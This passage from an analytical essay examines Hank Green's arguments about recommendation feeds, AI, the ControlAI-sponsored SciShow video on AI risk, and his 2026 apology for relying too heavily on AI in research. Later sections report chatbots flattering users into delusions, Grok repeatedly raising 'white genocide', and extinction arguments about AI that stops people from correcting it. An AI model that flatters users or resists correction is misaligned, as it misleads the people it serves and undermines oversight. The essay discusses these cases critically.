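All these experiments also leave out the arms race central to Green's argument, in which people choose what to make once they know what the feed rewards. The experiments change what some users see while creators go on making the same things for everyone else. To show how creators respond, a platform would have to change its ranking for everybody for a long time. Partly for this reason, Stray and colleagues expect a change by the platforms themselves to have a larger effect than the one they tested. The weak effects on opinion are therefore only modest evidence against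 Green. And since the studies cover social networks rather than YouTube or TikTok, they can support his claims about video only by analogy.

### Yellow journalism

Green draws hope from the newspapers of the 1890s. In his account, cheap printing and a growing advertising market meant that papers made money by getting bigger rather than by being useful to loyal readers. They filled their pages with crime, vice and foreign danger, and owners such as William Randolph Hearst and Joseph Pulitzer got "fabulously wealthy". Then readers tired of this "yellow journalism", and papers began to build trusted brands. He takes this as proof that "there is always a market for the truth".

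He gave Sharma a fuller version, in which readers learned to recognise the manipulations and headline writers eventually ran out of new ones that people wouldn't notice. Newsrooms then had to compete on credibility. He said that by the 1980s, when he was born, getting a big story wrong was a financial crisis for a paper.

He apologised to historians for simplifying, and he had reason to. He said the papers had probably brought on "a whole war", presumably the Spanish-American War of 1898, but historians dispute how much the press contributed to it. His story also covers some ninety years, and readers' better judgement may be only part of why papers became less sensational in that time. Many American cities went from several competing papers to one, and a paper without a rival has less need for lurid headlines.

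A more awkward problem is that fed-up readers made newspapers better, whereas in his account of TikTok, fed-up viewers leave and the product gets worse. Both can happen, depending on where people go and whether the company minds losing them. A reader tired of one newspaper could ask for another by name the next morning, but someone on a swipe feed can only skip the video or close the app.

Green seems aware of the gap. He told Sharma he thought people would change, then the market, then the platforms, but said, "I can't work through how that happens mechanistically, which worries me." He feared the problem might be harder this time and the correction might never come. He was more confident in the Time essay, where he wrote that he could not help believing the history would repeat itself.

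### What he asks for, and what he did

In the essay, he asks creators to stop flattening everything into spectacle and tells them that doing so is bad for business in the long run. He compares continuing to do so to running a supermarket tabloid. Hearst and Pulitzer are awkward examples for that advice because, by his own account, they did very well out of spectacle.

Green asks platforms to admit that their recommendation systems are not neutral. This is a mild request, and he proposes no particular ranking or law. He told Sharma that the companies probably won't act against their financial interests, so an admission may be as much as he expects. He also asks users to look for media in which they still choose what to watch. People can act on this request soonest, though they would have to resist products that he says are very good at keeping them watching.

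His most practical response was to change his own business. Complexly became a nonprofit in 2026, and he and John gave up their equity in it. Hank joined the board and kept hosting some shows, while John became "founder emeritus". According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, the studio had about 80 employees and had received $4.8 million in philanthropic funding the year before. It committed $8.5 million to new content. John said they had always worried about relying too much on advertising, and he hoped the change would make room for shows that had never made sense commercially.

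About a tenth of Complexly's revenue came from YouTube's revenue share, and the studio estimated that another tenth came from fans on the crowdfunding site Patreon. In 2022 Green had said that up to a third came directly from YouTube. The studio now seems to depend less on advertising, though the two YouTube figures may not count the same things.

Complexly still depends on YouTube, which distributes its videos, shares advertising money with it and helps to fund it. YouTube was one of the nonprofit's first supporters, along with the broadcaster PBS and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. Green said Complexly's job was to make educational videos "that people choose to watch", in competition with cat videos and the YouTube star MrBeast. As a nonprofit, the studio can make videos that few people will click on, but YouTube still may not recommend them.

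The plan also relies on the audience's trust, which came under strain within months. In August, Lindsay (2026) reported in *Hank Green's problem is not with AI* that Green had admitted using AI in his research for a recent Complexly video. Lindsay called the episode a cautionary tale for other creators.

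## From recommendation feeds to AI systems, 2025–2026

Green had been warning people about AI for months by the time he admitted relying on it too much. One warning was a video called "This Is Going to Be Very Messy", which was online by March 2026. According to an unsigned online summary, *Hank Green on AI's Real Danger, Who Controls How We See Reality*, he starts with present problems such as AI-generated junk and energy use, and ends with distant ones, including mass unemployment and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He is less worried about superintelligence, according to the summary, than about people losing control of their own view of reality to recommendation algorithms and large language models, and about a handful of companies running both.

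That ranking is based on the summary, whose wording may not be Green's. But he put the central idea in his own words to The Verge in February 2026. "We are all controlled by AI all of the time already," he said, referring to recommendation algorithms, and he thought this had been true for ten years. He argued that what people pay attention to builds their values and their picture of the world, so whoever chooses what they see has a great deal of power.

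He thought society had "ceded a lot more power than we thought" by leaving those choices to software. On swipe feeds such as TikTok, Shorts and Instagram's Reels, he said, people have given up the decision entirely and prefer it that way. He also saw a double standard in how people accept a platform that ranks purely for profit. If it promoted sociable content over outrage, they would accuse it of trying to be god, though he said the platforms already "are god".

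The summary also reports a contrast between social media, which fractures audiences, and AI, which is "a narrowing technology" with fewer companies and more control. The claim about social media fits what he told Sharma about silos. The claim about AI is less certain, because the large feeds also belonged to a few companies. The difference may be clearer in the number of voices. Ten YouTubers asked about a vaccine would give ten answers, whereas ten people who ask one chatbot may get much the same answer. But a chatbot that agrees with whoever is using it would give each of them a different answer, and then AI would split audiences too.

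In the second half of the video, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that concentration won't last. He predicts that small, specialised models that can run on phones will replace the giant ones, and that today's leading companies will lose their advantage. That hasn't happened so far, and a few large companies still make the strongest models.

### Training on creators' videos

Green's complaint about YouTube's own AI resembles older complaints about terms that creators can't refuse. He told The Verge that YouTube was using creators' videos to train AI without saying so openly. As he paraphrased the company's reasoning, YouTube could put the permission in its licence, everyone would agree because they weren't going to stop uploading, and it could then call the data consensual. He publicly criticised the practice and got "basically radio silence" from the company, which had often responded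 to him before. He guessed that the race to build a "digital god" had made the big technology companies more ruthless.

The revenue share doesn't help creators here, because training a model on a video involves no viewer or advertisement. YouTube could gain a lot from a creator's back catalogue and owe nothing extra under the formula Green has praised for years.

He was calmer about competition from AI-generated videos. He defined "slop" as something a person makes by typing a prompt and posting the result, and he expected people to learn to recognise it and get bored. Patel, his interviewer, objected that this conflicted with Green's own argument, because people who have handed their choices to a feed can't tell it to stop showing them slop. Green answered that they would watch some of it, as they watch dashcam crashes, but that it wouldn't be the kind of thing they wanted.

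Patel made the stronger argument in this exchange. Green's whole case against feeds is that people spend time on things they wouldn't have chosen. He has also been less calm about Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator. The Daily Dot's *Pure fad, pure novelty* describes him scrolling through Sora 2 clips and asking for "a single reason" why the generator should exist.

### "We've Lost Control of AI"

Green presented a more alarming view of AI in 2025, when he hosted the SciShow video "We've Lost Control of AI". SciShow made it with ControlAI, a campaign group that, according to the video channel Rational Animations, wants to raise awareness of the risk of human extinction from AI and push governments to act. The video warns of catastrophe, compares AI development with the Manhattan Project and directs viewers to ControlAI's political campaigning tools. Its critics describe it in some detail but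 don't mention any discussion of recommendation feeds.

One of them, fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), objects that ControlAI financed the whole video, so the video itself was the advertisement. It also says Green skipped the word "extinction" when he read aloud, otherwise almost verbatim, a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The statement calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The omission made the video milder, which fits poorly with the charge that he was spreading doom, but it also kept viewers from hearing the sponsor's main worry.

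More broadly, the essay argues that stories about extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as environmental damage and its use against marginalised groups. It compares them to the ghost tours of Savannah, Georgia, which entertain visitors without dwelling on the city's slave trade. Carl Brown, who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, made a similar complaint in a video. After ControlAI approached him about working together, he said the group felt to him like "a propaganda arm of the AI industry".

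Both critics thought Green should have instead used the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which also names disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations. That is a fair point about emphasis. But the essay's author is wrong to say that the statement Green cited was not the one signed by several Nobel laureates. Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, who both won Nobel Prizes in 2024, had signed it. The suggestion that ControlAI speaks for AI companies is also weak, because the essay's author admits being unable to establish who funds the group.

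Neither Green nor SciShow seems to have answered these critics publicly. Some of Complexly's other work covers what they said was missing. In *What are the possible Futures of AI?*, Crash Course promises episodes on misinformation, surveillance and authoritarianism, and the list of dangers in "This Is Going to Be Very Messy" begins with present harms. The worry about sponsors is harder to dismiss. SciShow made another video, *AI Doesn't Need To Be Self-Aware To Be Dangerous*, in partnership with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also campaigns on AI risk. Complexly tells donors it is trustworthy, so it has reason to be careful about letting campaigners pay for videos on their own cause.

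### How far the comparison goes

The SciShow video warns of people losing control of AI, while "This Is Going to Be Very Messy" warns of a few companies having too much control over it. A person can reasonably fear both, but a remedy for one may make the other worse. The essay on fromjason.xyz argues that the licences ControlAI wants would end open-source models, which anyone can download and run, and leave the technology with a few billionaires. If so, the campaign Green promoted would worsen the danger he reportedly ranks highest. Licences that covered only the most powerful models might avoid this, though the essay's author doesn't trust promises of exemptions.

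Green links feeds to AI mainly through their unforeseen harms. He told The Verge that he expected AI to be "bad in a way that we don't predict", as the social internet had been. His example was chatbots so agreeable that they encourage users' delusions. He said everybody had thought people would fall in love with AI, but nobody predicted that it would be "so nice to you that you'd go crazy". According to the summary of his video, people write to him convinced that they have made scientific breakthroughs with a chatbot's help.

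The way developers train chatbots helps explain the flattery. In one common method, people compare two answers to the same question, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the one they preferred. Suppose people pick the more flattering of two equally accurate answers 55 times out of 100. That preference is slight but consistent, so training on many such pairs will teach the model to flatter.

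A rating is therefore a proxy objective, just as watch time is. Green described a small example of the result to Sharma. He had asked a chatbot to find a mistake in something he was writing, and when he questioned its answer, it replied that checking was one of the reasons he was better than most people. He remembered thinking, "My God, lay off."

According to the summary, Green calls this an alignment problem, meaning a failure to make an AI system do what people want. The idea that a feed ranked by watch time fails in the same way is an inference, and it doesn't quite match his view that algorithms create silos because they work so well. Such a feed gives the company what it wants at the viewer's expense, whereas a chatbot that reinforces delusions may not benefit anyone, including its maker.

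Deliberate influence by platforms is a separate problem. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* discusses a period in 2025 when Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, kept bringing up "white genocide", and treats it as a case of platforms using AI against their own users. In his video, Green reportedly cites Musk's statement that Grok will influence people to have more babies. A perfectly obedient model could do that, so better alignment, in the sense of making models follow their makers' wishes, would not solve the problem Green is said to fear most.

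Recommendation feeds and AI systems are less alike in what they can do. A ranker puts existing videos in order, and viewers can skip any they dislike. A chatbot writes something new, and an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks using other software) can send messages, run code or spend money. An agent's mistakes can do damage before anyone notices them.

People also tend to come to a chatbot with a question, whereas on a swipe feed they take what arrives. Patel described his seven-year-old daughter arguing with Google's Gemini about space, and Green thought this was a good use of the chatbot. He expects AI tutors to be useful too, as long as teachers still supply the motivation and human connection. In such cases, people using a language model regain some of the choice they lost to feeds, and Green's argument about lost agency has to account for that.

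The gap matters most for the SciShow video. Arguments for extinction risk generally depend on AI systems that pursue their own goals and can stop people from correcting them. No feed has done this. In 2012, YouTube's staff simply changed their feed's target from clicks to watch time. The history of feeds is good evidence that companies will choose flawed targets and keep them while they are profitable. It provides very little evidence about whether people could lose the ability to change those targets, so that evidence has to come from AI agents themselves.

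### The August 2026 apology

At the end of July 2026, viewers noticed Green saying "I appreciate the pushback" in a new video. Chatbots often use the phrase when a user disagrees with them, and some viewers concluded that a chatbot had written his script. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘I’m mortified’* that Green said he had improvised the line in response to a guest. But Green admitted in a since-deleted post on X that he had used ChatGPT to research the script.

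His account of the line is plausible. Daphne Ippolito, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Scientific American that people who rely heavily on AI for writing begin to talk like it (*Science YouTuber Hank Green used AI to research his videos*).

Green had been open about this use of AI. Earlier in the year he told Sharma that it was a useful first step in research, especially on subjects he knew little about, because it found him papers to read without his having to trace citations by hand. But he warned that "you don't know what it's missing". He disliked AI first drafts because his ideas came to him while drafting, and he had told Digiday that any words written by ChatGPT in a script were "a failure of the policy". In August he confessed to overusing AI, but nothing he admitted broke that policy. Many fans were still angry. Axios' *AI is entertainment's scarlet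 letter* (2026) observed that people now treat using a chatbot to guide one's thinking like having it generate the whole work.

In a long apology on Reddit, Green said he had relied "too heavily on AI as a research aid". He said it found papers quickly but had not left him free to find his own ways into a subject. He blamed pressure to finish small videos fast and move on to more important work, and said he was moving so quickly that his own process wasn't clear to him. Pearl (2026), in *YouTuber Hank Green Is Facing a Fan Revolt Over His AI Use*, quotes him on the dopamine he got from language models and from "doing more and more and more and more", which he called "careless". His wife and brother had told him it wasn't healthy.

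He paused two daily word puzzles, SMUSH and 4×3, and videos on his personal channel, hankschannel. He did not renounce AI and said he was "not a pure AI-hater", but he was disturbed by how companies train their models, concentrate economic power and affect the climate.

Some commentators blamed the business Green works in more than he did. Lindsay argued that Green's problem was burnout rather than AI, and that all creators would soon face the same problem. Garbage Day's *An AI Has No Reason To Tell You That You’re Spiraling* traced the trouble to social media, which it said makes people feel they must always be posting. It argued that a human collaborator would tell an overworked creator to slow down, but a chatbot has no incentive to. The YouTuber Carthu's Dojo put more of the blame on chatbots, which he said make people feel smarter and more knowledgeable than they are.

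Green's words partly support each explanation. He spoke of pressure and of having overcommitted himself, but he didn't say that YouTube's algorithm had forced the pace. The puzzles also weaken the case that feeds alone were responsible, since no recommendation algorithm required him to make word games. He is rich and well established, and could have slowed down more easily than most creators. But after nearly twenty years in a business that rewards each new upload, he may keep up the pace without an algorithm pushing him.

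Although Green didn't draw the parallel himself, the episode resembles his complaint about feeds in one respect. ChatGPT determined which papers he saw first, much as a feed determines which videos people see. Scientific American noted that a chatbot used this way can shape a communicator's understanding before they start explaining a subject. The molecular biologist Raven Baxter told the magazine that she prefers to ask other scientists about subjects outside her expertise. That takes longer than using a chatbot, as did Green's old method of following citations, which he had described to Sharma as "hit and miss and slow".
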